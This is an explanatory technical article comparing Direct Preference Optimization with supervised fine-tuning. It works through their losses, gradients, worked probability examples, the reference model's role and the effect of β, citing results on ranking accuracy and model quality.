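# How Direct Preference Optimization differs from supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations

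## What supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations does

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) both change how a language model answers after its initial training on a large body of general text. SFT uses prompts that each come with one example answer, and it makes those answers more probable. In DPO, each prompt comes with two answers, one marked better and one marked worse, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and they apply it to models that have usually been through SFT.

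Supervised fine-tuning and Direct Preference Optimization both adjust the model's weights by gradient descent, taking many small steps that each reduce a measure of error. Both work from a fixed dataset, and neither needs the model to generate text during training. They differ in which answers each step makes more or less probable.

### Completions and their probabilities

A language model takes a text and gives a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Generating an answer means picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. A full answer to a prompt is a completion. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the probability of a completion y to a prompt x as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

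π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

A model defines a probability distribution over all possible completions for each prompt. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term which in reinforcement learning means a rule for choosing actions. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, apply the term to language models by treating each token as an action and the preceding text as the situation in which the model takes it.

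Multiplying hundreds of small numbers is awkward, so training code works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For example, a completion of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.20. The logarithms of the token probabilities are −0.693, −0.223 and −0.693, and they add up to −1.609, which is the logarithm of 0.20. This sum is the completion's log-probability. A log-probability is always zero or below, and doubling a completion's probability always adds 0.693 to its log-probability.

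### Two kinds of data

SFT needs demonstrations. A demonstration is a prompt paired with one completion for the model to imitate, such as the question "Where is the capital of the US?" and the answer "Washington, DC". The completion may come from a human expert or a stronger model.

DPO needs preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two completions, one of which a judge has marked as better. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One completion suggests a short apology with a new date. The other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it. The first is the chosen completion, or winner, and the second is the rejected completion, or loser. The label only compares the two completions, so the winner can still be a poor answer.

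Demonstrations and preferences usually enter training at different times. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a large collection of documents, which for Meta's Llama 3 contained more than 15 trillion tokens. The pretrained model is good at continuing text but bad at answering questions. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of an online textbook on learning from human feedback, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A pretrained model may well continue it with a question about the capital of Germany, since lists of questions are common on the web. SFT then teaches the model the question-and-answer format, and training on preferences comes last. One reason for adding this last stage, Rafailov and colleagues note, is that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer themselves. In *Direct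 Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Tülu 3 and Llama 3 Instruct among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant of it.

### The loss and its gradient

The SFT loss, the number that training tries to make small, is minus the average log-probability of the demonstrations:

L_SFT = − average over demonstrations (x, y) of log π(y | x)

A demonstration contributes 1.609 to this average if the policy gives it probability 0.20, 0.105 at probability 0.90, and nothing at probability 1. Pretraining uses the same loss. According to *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, the data and some practical settings differ. Developers usually mask the prompt so that only the completion's tokens count toward the loss and the model does not learn to write users' questions. They also take steps that are typically ten to a hundred times smaller than in pretraining.

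A single token is enough to show what one step does. At each position the network produces a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, known as a logit. To turn the logits into probabilities, the softmax function exponentiates each of them and divides by the total. Writing z for the logits, the log-probability of the target token (the one that the demonstration contains) is

log p(target) = z(target) − log Σ exp(z(v)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

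The first term contributes 1 to the gradient at the target's own logit and nothing anywhere else. The second term contributes minus p(v) at the logit of every token v, the target included. Together:

- at the target token: 1 − p(target)
- at every other token v: −p(v)

A gradient step adds these amounts, times the step size, to the logits. (*Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) gives the same expressions with the signs reversed because it differentiates the loss, which training reduces.) The amount for the target shrinks as the policy learns the target, from 0.99 when its probability is 0.01 to 0.05 when its probability is 0.95.

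The downward pushes on the other tokens come entirely from the second term, which is there only to make the probabilities sum to one. Nothing in the loss refers to bad answers, because the data contain no answers marked as bad. Suppose a demonstration begins "The Sun is a star", and after "The Sun is a" the policy gives probability 0.10 to "giant", which could lead to a good sentence about a giant ball of plasma, and 0.10 to "planet", which is an error. One SFT step lowers both logits by the same amount, because the size of the decrease depends on how probable a token was, not on whether it was a good choice.

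Two papers reach this conclusion by rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning, where a model tries out actions and a reward scores them. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) treats the next token as sampled from the policy and derives the reward that would produce the SFT gradient. That reward is one divided by the target's probability when the sampled token matches the demonstration, and zero for every other token. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) takes the tokens from the demonstrations instead and finds that each receives the same credit of 1. The numbers differ because the tokens come from different places, but neither account includes a penalty. A method that treats "planet" as worse than "giant" has to get that information from somewhere else.

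### One step on four completions

The following example illustrates the arithmetic for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Suppose a prompt has only four possible completions, A, B, C and D, and the policy initially gives them probabilities 0.20, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. A judge compared A with B and preferred A, so A is the winner and B the loser. Nobody has compared C or D with anything. Each completion has its own logit, which training can change without changing the other three, so a whole completion behaves like one token in the formulas above.

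SFT uses A as a demonstration and ignores the judge's opinion of B. With a step size of 1, far larger than anyone would use in practice, the step looks like this:

| Completion | Label | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | winner | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.434 |
| B | loser | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.261 |
| C | none | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.217 |
| D | none | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.088 |

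The last column comes from multiplying each starting probability by the exponential of its change in logit, which gives 0.4451, 0.2681, 0.2222 and 0.0905, and then dividing each result by their total of 1.026. The loss on A falls from 1.609 to 0.835. A second step would raise A's logit by only 0.566. With enough steps, A's probability would approach 1 and the other three would approach 0.

B's probability fell by about 35 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for C and 12 per cent for D. B fell furthest only because it began as the most probable of the three. SFT did not use the judge's opinions of B and C, so every number in the table would be the same if the judge had thought B excellent and C dreadful.

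Treating the logits as independent is a large simplification. In a real network all completions share the same weights, so a training step on A also changes the probabilities of completions that resemble A, and can even raise the probability of the rejected completion.

SFT pushes down good alternatives along with bad ones, and Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue in *LP-SFT* that this matters a lot. They found that pretrained models often spread their probability almost evenly over a handful of plausible next tokens, and that ordinary SFT concentrates it on the one token in the demonstration. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on data from several domains, its score on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 69.5 to 51.6 per cent with one attempt per problem. With sixteen attempts per problem, only one of which had to be correct, it fell from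 89.4 to 85.8 per cent.

They then added a term to the loss that preserves the relative probabilities of the original model's most probable tokens, excluding the target token, whose probability can still rise. With this term, the scores were 64.2 and 89.2 per cent. Since the term acts only on the alternatives to the target, the recovery is fair evidence that much of the damage in this experiment occurred because SFT doesn't control how probability is divided among them. This probably did not cause all of the damage, because single-attempt accuracy stayed below its starting level. The people who ran the comparison also proposed the remedy.

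### What a fully trained SFT model reproduces

Now suppose that ten people answer the prompt instead of one. Six write A, two write B, two write C and nobody writes D. SFT averages its pushes over all ten answers. On A's logit, the six A answers each contribute 1 − p(A) and the other four each contribute −p(A), so the average push is 0.6 − p(A). In general, the average push on a completion's logit is the share of demonstrators who wrote that completion minus the probability that the policy gives it.

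The pushes from the starting probabilities are +0.4 on A, −0.2 on B, −0.1 on C and −0.1 on D. They vanish only when the policy matches the demonstrators, with probabilities of 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.2 for C and, in the limit, 0 for D. B ends up with a fifth of the probability because a fifth of the people wrote it, and a judge's view that B is worse than A has no effect on this.

The general statement uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a demonstrators' distribution q and a policy π,

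KL(q ‖ π) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / π(y) ), with the sum running over all completions y.

The KL divergence KL(q ‖ π) is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, which Lambert cites as Gibbs' inequality. The average SFT loss is exactly the sum of this divergence and the entropy of q, which measures how varied the demonstrators' answers are. Training cannot change the entropy, so minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the demonstrators' distribution to the policy, as Zeng and colleagues point out. In the example with ten people, the loss starts at 1.39, of which 0.95 is entropy and 0.44 is KL divergence, so training can bring it no lower than 0.95.

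*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) shows that the target of standard SFT at each token puts all probability on the observed token and none on any alternative. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) likewise writes the loss at each token as a KL divergence from such a target to the model. This is consistent with SFT teaching the policy the mixture of answers in the demonstrations. Each demonstration on its own trains the policy towards certainty about one answer, but when demonstrators answer differently, these effects balance when the policy gives each answer in the proportion in which it occurs.

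A model that imitates its demonstrators perfectly makes each mistake as often as they do. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer may want a model to know about the misconception but does not want it to assert the misconception in half of its answers. SFT on a representative sample of people's answers would train the model to assert it that often. The developer could clean the data by deleting the two demonstrations of B, which would push B's probability towards zero. This is sensible when someone can spot the bad demonstrations, but SFT would then treat B the same way as D, because neither appears in the demonstrations.

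The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence also matters. KL(q ‖ π) grows without limit as the policy's probability for something the demonstrators do write approaches zero. Probability on completions they never write increases the divergence only indirectly, by leaving less for the others. With the ten people and the starting policy, KL(q ‖ π) is 0.44, while the reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ q), is infinite, because the policy gives 0.10 to D and the demonstrators give it nothing. SFT minimises KL(q ‖ π), which researchers call "forward" KL. They describe its effect as mode-covering, meaning that the trained policy spreads out until it covers everything in the demonstrations. Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe SFT this way too in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*. A model that cannot fit the demonstrators exactly therefore tends to keep some probability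 on completions that no demonstrator would write, in order to cover all the ones they would.

The result about the optimum assumes an unlimited supply of demonstrations and a policy flexible enough to match any distribution. Real datasets often hold a single completion per prompt, and minimising the loss on such data would mean memorising that completion, as the repeated steps on A showed. Training may also fail to reach the minimum. Zeng and colleagues observe that the loss cannot be minimised exactly for policies like neural networks, where it is not convex (it does not form a single smooth bowl with one lowest point), and they know of no study of how the remaining error affects performance. The demonstrators' distribution is therefore best read as the target of SFT, and a given model may stop well short of it.

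DPO adds the rejected completion to each training example, and its update raises the log-probability of the preferred completion relative to that of the rejected one. DPO measures the gap between the two against a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model from which training starts, and the update shrinks as the gap grows.

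## How DPO raises one completion and lowers the other

The DPO loss is derived from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older and more laborious way of using preference pairs. In RLHF, developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to score completions according to people's preferences. They then have the policy generate completions and use reinforcement learning to adjust it so that its completions score higher. This requires several networks and a lot of text generation during training. Rafailov and colleagues showed algebraically that the same goal can be written as a loss on the preference pairs themselves, which needs no reward model.

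### From a reward to a policy

The policy in RLHF should earn a high reward r(x, y) on average, and it should stay close to the reference model, π_ref. For each prompt x, training maximises

(average of r(x, y) over completions y drawn from π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that without this penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the single completion with the highest reward.

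The four completions A, B, C and D illustrate the trade-off between reward and penalty. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. Suppose A has a reward of 0.693 (the logarithm of 2), the others have a reward of 0, and β is 1. A policy identical to the reference model has an average reward of 0.139 and no penalty. A policy that always answers A has a reward of 0.693 but a penalty of 1.609, for a total of −0.916. The best policy is somewhere between these two.

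Finding it takes one rearrangement, which Lambert writes out line by line. The KL divergence is itself an average over completions drawn from π, so it can go under the same average as the reward. The whole objective then equals

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

where

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), with the sum running over all completions. Z(x) is a normalising constant, the number that makes the probabilities in π* add up to one. Z(x) does not depend on π, so training can only change the KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

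In the example, A's probability doubles before rescaling and Z is 1.2. The best policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.333 each, C 0.25 and D 0.083, and its total is 0.182. With a smaller β, the same reward changes the probabilities much more. At β = 0.1, it would multiply A's probability by 1,024 before rescaling, and A would end at 0.996.

Nobody can use this formula directly on a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible completion. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ completions of just ten tokens. But the formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

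r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, β times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. In the example with β = 1, it is 0.511 for A and −0.182 for each of the others. Adding log Z, which is 0.182, recovers the original rewards of 0.693 and 0. The equation still contains Z(x), but Z(x) is the same for every completion of a given prompt.

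### From comparisons to a loss

Preference pairs contain no rewards, only a record of which answer a judge preferred. To connect the two, RLHF and DPO both use the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things by comparing them in pairs. It gives the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ as

exp(r(x, y₁)) / ( exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) ) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

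where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through 1/2 at z = 0. Two answers with equal rewards are a coin toss. An answer that leads by 0.693 wins two comparisons in three, and one that leads by 2.197 wins nine in ten. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as rewards of 1 and 0.

That property removes Z(x). Both completions in a pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and disappears when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is the margin:

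margin = β log( π(winner | x) / π_ref(winner | x) ) − β log( π(loser | x) / π_ref(loser | x) )

The last step puts the policy in training in the place of the unknown π* and adjusts its weights to make the judges' recorded verdicts as probable as possible:

L_DPO = − average over preference pairs of log σ(margin)

DPO maximises the probability of the recorded preference between two completions, whereas SFT maximises the probability of a single text. The DPO loss on a pair depends on four log-probabilities, those of the preferred and rejected completions under both the policy and the reference model.

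Cancelling Z(x) means that the pairs cannot show whether all the completions for a prompt have high rewards or all have low ones. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this ambiguity does no harm, because adding a constant to the reward of every completion for a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. They also prove that any reward function can be written as an implicit reward after such a shift, provided that the reference model gives every completion nonzero probability.

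The Bradley–Terry model is harder to justify. It assumes that each answer has one score and that every comparison follows from these scores. Raheja and Pochhi list ways in which real preferences break this assumption. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Different annotators also want different things, and pairwise comparisons cannot separate groups with different preferences. A DPO model that fits its data perfectly may therefore still be fitting scores that match no one's preferences. RLHF usually makes the same assumption, so this is no reason to prefer it to DPO.

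Raheja and Pochhi add that the KL penalty from the original objective holds only at the optimum. The derivation gives no guarantee about the policy partway through training, when developers may well stop.

### The gradient and its weight

DPO usually starts with the policy as an exact copy of the reference model. Every implicit reward and every margin is then zero, so every pair has a loss of 0.693. This holds even for the pair in the example, where the policy gives the losing completion twice the probability of the winning one.

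To find which way a step moves the policy, differentiate the loss. The slope of −log σ(m) is −σ(−m). The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so they vanish from the derivative of the margin. A gradient step on one pair therefore moves the policy's weights by the step size times

β × σ(−margin) × [ ∇ log π(winner | x) − ∇ log π(loser | x) ]

(An appendix to the DPO paper prints this with winner and loser swapped inside σ, which would give the most weight to the pairs the policy already orders correctly. The version in the main text is the right one.)

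The first term in the square brackets is exactly the SFT update for the winner, and the second is the SFT update for the loser with its sign reversed. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the gradient into a positive part and a negative part that share one weight, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) treats the deliberate lowering of the loser's probability as a key distinction between DPO and SFT. DPO lowers the probability of a particular completion because a judge rejected it, which SFT never does.

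The shared weight σ(−margin) is the probability, under the policy's implicit rewards, that the rejected completion is preferred to the chosen one. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin is 0. It falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4, but never reaches zero. If training on other pairs has pushed a pair's margin down to −2, its weight is 0.88. DPO therefore gives the largest weights to the pairs that the policy still gets wrong.

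SFT gives the gradient of each demonstration's log-probability a weight of 1 throughout training. Its gradient on the logits shrinks only as the policy's probability for the demonstration approaches 1. DPO's weight shrinks as the policy comes to favor the winner over the loser more strongly than the reference model does. DPO can therefore almost stop training on a pair while the policy still gives both completions very low probability.

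How fast the weight fades depends on β, which Rafailov and colleagues set to 0.1 by default. At that setting, the weight falls to 0.1 when the margin reaches 2.197, which means changing the gap between the two log-probabilities by 21.97. The odds of the winner against the loser must grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, this takes a change of only about 0.22 per token in answers of a hundred tokens. Still, training at β = 0.1 keeps widening a pair's gap for a long time.

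SLiC-HF, a method from about the same time as DPO, uses a different loss. It applies the full push until the winner's log-probability exceeds the loser's by a fixed amount, and no push after that (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*).

An experiment at LinkedIn suggests how much the loser term can matter. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems, keeping the prompts and winners fixed and changing only which model wrote the losers. Success on held-out problems was 59.7 per cent when the losers came from a model of the same size and 63.3 per cent when they came from a one-billion-parameter model. The two datasets would be identical for SFT on the winners, which would not use the losers. Every loser had failed at least one test, so the gain did not come from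 better labels.

### One DPO step on four completions

In the earlier example, suppose that A is the winner, B is the loser and each completion's logit is independent of the others. SFT on A pushed the four logits by +0.8, −0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. SFT on B would push them by −0.2, +0.6, −0.3 and −0.1. DPO subtracts the second set of pushes from the first, which gives +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C and D.

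The terms that make the probabilities add up to one cancel because they are the same for the winner and the loser. We can choose the step size so that step size × β × 1/2 equals 1, which means a step size of 20 if β is 0.1.

| Completion | Label | Before | Change in logit under DPO | After the DPO step | After the SFT step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | winner | 0.20 | +1 | 0.498 | 0.434 |
| B | loser | 0.40 | −1 | 0.135 | 0.261 |
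| C | none | 0.30 | 0 | 0.275 | 0.217 |
| D | none | 0.10 | 0 | 0.092 | 0.088 |

The DPO column comes from multiplying A's probability by e, dividing B's by e, and then dividing all four values by their sum, 1.091. The sizes of the two steps depend on arbitrary settings, so the useful comparison is where A's gain came from. B supplied 89 per cent of it under DPO and 59 per cent under SFT, where C supplied most of the rest.

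C was three times as likely as D before the DPO step and still is after it. The step changed neither logit, so rescaling shrank both probabilities by the same factor. The SFT step lowered C's logit by 0.3 and D's by 0.1, which cut the odds from 3 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1. In this simple setting, DPO doesn't change the ratio of C's probability to D's, which is reasonable because nobody compared them.

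The combined share of C and D can still change. Here it fell from 0.40 to 0.367, because A gained more than B lost. With a push of 0.3 instead of 1, it would have risen, with C going from 0.30 to 0.310. C and D gain as long as the winner's probability, after its increase but before rescaling, is lower than the loser's original probability. Once the loser has little probability left, any further gain for the winner has to come from completions that no judge has looked at.

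In this setting, the winner's probability always rises, whatever the starting probabilities. The update multiplies it by the largest of the factors (e for A, 1/e for B and 1 for C and D), then divides all four probabilities by their new total. That total is the average of the factors, weighted by the old probabilities, so it is smaller than the largest factor. The same argument shows that the loser's probability always falls. The argument doesn't hold in a real network, where an update that lowers the loser's probability can lower the winner's too.

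After the step, the gap between A's and B's log-probabilities has grown by 2. If β is 1, the margin is 2 and the weight drops to 0.12, so the next push is 0.24. If β is 0.1, the margin is 0.2, the weight is 0.45 and the next push is 0.90.

### Pushing down without a weight

Training a model against bad text predates DPO. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) tried to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their model always picked the most probable next token, an average of 43 per cent of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5 per cent in human text. They kept the usual loss on the correct token and added −log(1 − p(c)) for each unwanted token c. They treated tokens that had already occurred in the text as unwanted. The models trained this way repeated themselves less and predicted text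 about as well as before.

That extra term shrinks as the unwanted token becomes less likely, because its downward push on the token's logit equals the token's probability. At a probability of 0.01, the push is only 0.01.

Rafailov and colleagues included a method called "unlikelihood" among their baselines, but its loss differs from the original unlikelihood loss. It maximises log π(winner) and minimises log π(loser), with an optional coefficient between 0 and 1 on the loser's term. With the coefficient at 1, its gradient is the DPO gradient without the weight. The push down on the loser's logit is 1 − p, which grows as the loser becomes less probable. The table below compares the size of that push, from the loser's term alone, for a loser whose probability starts at 0.40. The DPO columns leave out the constant factor β and assume that the winner's probability has not moved.

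| Loser's probability | Welleck and colleagues | No weight | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.00025 | 0.30 |

The weight's effect builds up over training. Suppose the DPO step on A and B is repeated a hundred times. Without the weight, the gap between their log-probabilities grows by 200. With the weight, and with step sizes chosen so that the first update is the same size as without it, the gap grows by about 36 at β = 0.1 and by about 6 at β = 1.

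The unweighted version failed on more complex tasks. Rafailov and colleagues used it to continue film reviews in a positive tone, but left it out of their summarisation and dialogue experiments because its output there was generally meaningless. The method is named after a technique for reducing repetition, yet both of the Reddit summaries printed in their appendix end up repeating one word. One begins "girl when when when" and continues with "when" for many lines. The other produces a fragment about an old woman tripping before it also starts repeating "when".

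Two samples and a general description are weak evidence, and the paper gives neither a failure rate nor the coefficient used for the samples. Deleting the weight also removes the reference model, which enters the DPO gradient only through the weight. The experiment therefore does not show whether a weight computed without a reference model would have prevented the collapse.

Better evidence on the weight comes from machine unlearning, where developers try to make a model forget part of its training data. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used a benchmark in which a model had to forget some of the invented biographies of 200 fictitious authors. The obvious method is to minimise the log-probability of the unwanted text, which is the losing completion's half of the unweighted loss. This worked briefly, but then the model's usefulness on everything else dropped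 to zero and it produced gibberish.

A loss that simply penalizes the log-probability of unwanted text has no lower bound, because a log-probability can keep falling forever. The gradient does not shrink even after the model has become very unlikely to produce that text, so each step can change the model by about as much as the last.

They remove the preferred completion from the DPO loss. The remaining loss lowers the probability of the unwanted text, with a weight that approaches zero as that text becomes improbable relative to the reference model. They prove that, under their assumptions, the model then moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly. Combined with ordinary training on the data to be kept, the method gave reasonable results when the model had to forget half of the biographies, whereas earlier methods struggled with a tenth. As β approaches zero, the weight no longer shrinks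 and the method becomes the earlier one that collapses. Because no preferred completions are involved, this comparison isolates the effect of the weighted downward push more cleanly than the DPO paper's baseline does.

When a training step lowers one completion's probability, the others between them gain what it loses. Suppose a step of size 1 only minimises the log-probability of D, the rarest of the four completions. D's logit falls by 0.9, while those of A, B and C rise by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, in proportion to their probabilities. D's probability drops from 0.10 to 0.032, and that of B, already the most probable, rises from 0.40 to 0.464. A's probability also falls, from 0.20 to 0.190, even though the step targeted only D. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* calls this concentration on the most probable outputs the squeezing effect and finds it strongest when the completion being pushed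 down is already improbable. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences.

In the DPO example, pushing the winner up cancelled this effect, so C and D kept their odds. Real completions are sequences of tokens, and the cancellation works only where the winner and loser share the same preceding text. After the first token where they differ, their contexts differ too. At every later position in the loser, DPO pushes the loser's token down without pushing a winner's token up in the same context, and the freed probability goes to whichever tokens the policy already favoured there. This could explain a model that repeats "when", though Rafailov and colleagues did not trace what produced their samples.

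DPO's weight slows the squeezing but doesn't prevent it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) measured standard DPO on Pythia-410M, a small open model, using Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. The log-probability of the losers fell by 26.35 and that of the winners by 11.90, while that of the model's most probable outputs rose by 5.85. The gap between winners and losers therefore widened by 14.45. For a pair whose gap widened by that much, with β = 0.1, the weight would still be 0.19, more than a third of its starting value.

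## What measuring against a reference model changes

The reference model enters the DPO loss through the implicit reward, which is β times the difference between a completion's log-probabilities under the policy and under the reference model. It is positive when the policy gives the completion more probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives less. The margin is the preferred completion's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, so it can be large even if both rewards are negative. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports that, across 16 DPO configurations for customer-service agents, a positive implicit reward on the preferred completions was a better guide than the margin to which version of the model to keep. The margin could be large even when the model had become less likely to give correct responses.

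### The reference model acts only through the weight

The reference model's log-probabilities are constants that a developer can compute once before training. They affect a pair's update only through its weight, σ(−margin), so the choice of reference model changes the size of that update and how soon it shrinks, but not its direction. Over a whole batch, the choice also affects the average direction, because it changes which pairs have the most weight.

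Suppose β is 0.1 and training has already moved the policy a little way from the reference model:

| | Winner | Loser | Winner minus loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −120 | −80 | −40 |
| Log-probability, policy | −118 | −83 | −35 |
| Change | +2 | −3 | +5 |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

The margin is 0.5. The weight has fallen by about a quarter, from 0.5 at the start to 0.38, even though the policy still gives the loser about 1.6 quadrillion times the winner's probability. Without the reference model, the margin would be 0.1 × (−35) = −3.5 and the weight would be 0.97.

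The reverse happens when the reference model already puts the winner 40 ahead in log-probability. DPO still starts that pair at a weight of 0.5, whereas a loss without a reference model would start it at 0.018, so the pair would have little effect on the update. In DPO, the same improvement over the reference model lowers the loss by the same amount on every pair, whatever the starting gap.

The gap must rise from −40 to 0 for the policy in the table to rank the winner first. The margin would then be 4, the weight would be 0.018, and the loss on the pair would have fallen from 0.693 to 0.018. Most of that fall would come before the ranking changed.

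### Wrong rankings that survive training

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures how often this matters. It defines ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which a model gives the winner at least as much probability as the loser. Most of the preference-tuned models tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and a DPO version of Zephyr 7B, scored below 60 per cent on common preference datasets.

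They also trained three models with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, and followed a sample of 1,000 training pairs. For Pythia-2.8B, fewer than a tenth of the pairs that began in the wrong order had changed order when validation loss was lowest. Most of the drop in loss came from widening the gap on pairs that were already in the right order. SFT on the preferred responses alone did not raise ranking accuracy much either.

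Answer length partly explains the low scores. Longer answers tend to have lower log-probabilities, and preferred answers are usually longer. On the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with human preferences, the Zephyr model ranked 42 per cent of pairs correctly, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. When Chen and colleagues divided each log-probability by the answer's length, the figure rose to 54 per cent.

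Later experiments found the same pattern. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with β set to 0.1. Its implicit rewards ranked 71.8 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, but its probabilities ranked only 49.5 per cent correctly. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, reached 55.9 per cent with DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

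Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, trace the problem to the objective. At the optimum, the policy's gap equals the reference model's gap plus the true reward difference divided by β. In the example, the policy makes the winner more likely than the loser only if the winner's reward is more than 4 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that means more than 98 per cent of judges prefer the winner. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives whenever the reference model's error is too large for the reward difference to offset.

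The algebra does not support that conclusion. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and the formula for the gap holds for both positive and negative gaps. With enough data, the DPO loss and the RLHF objective reach their optima at the same gap. The formula does show that RLHF with the same β can also keep a wrong ranking.

In practice, most wrong rankings probably remain because training ends long before the optimum. Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect optimisation would give the Zephyr model a ranking accuracy of 99 per cent on AlpacaFarm, for the middle of the range of β values they tried. The accuracy they observed was 42 per cent.

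A wrong ranking also does little damage by itself, because at log-probabilities of −118 and −83 the policy will practically never produce either text word for word. Training on the pair matters because it also changes the probabilities of similar answers. Chen and colleagues do not propose ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their Pythia runs, ranking accuracy and the model's win rate (how often a judge preferred its answers to a baseline's) rose together early in training. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

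### How β sets the length of the push

A pair's weight falls to 0.1 once the log-probability gap has grown by 2.197/β, so a smaller β means the gap must grow more before the weight drops that far. The last two columns of the table below apply this to the example, where the gap has grown by 5 and must grow by 40 to correct the ranking.

| β | Growth in the gap that cuts the weight to 0.1 | Weight after growth of 5 | Weight when the ranking flips |
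|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 0.08 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.38 | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | 220 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

At β = 0.5, DPO's push towards the preferred response has almost vanished long before that response becomes as likely as the rejected one. At β = 0.01, the push still has four-fifths of its starting strength when the preferred response overtakes the rejected one. β also multiplies the gradient directly, but this matters less because optimisers such as AdamW rescale each step by the typical size of recent gradients.

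Liu and colleagues tested the effect on two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, one from the Mistral family and the other Tulu 2. They used about 64,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored the answers. The quality scores below are win rates in per cent from AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 804 instructions with GPT-4's own. The rates are adjusted for GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

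| β | Mistral: quality | Mistral: ranking accuracy | Tulu 2: quality | Tulu 2: ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | unusable output | 68.0% |

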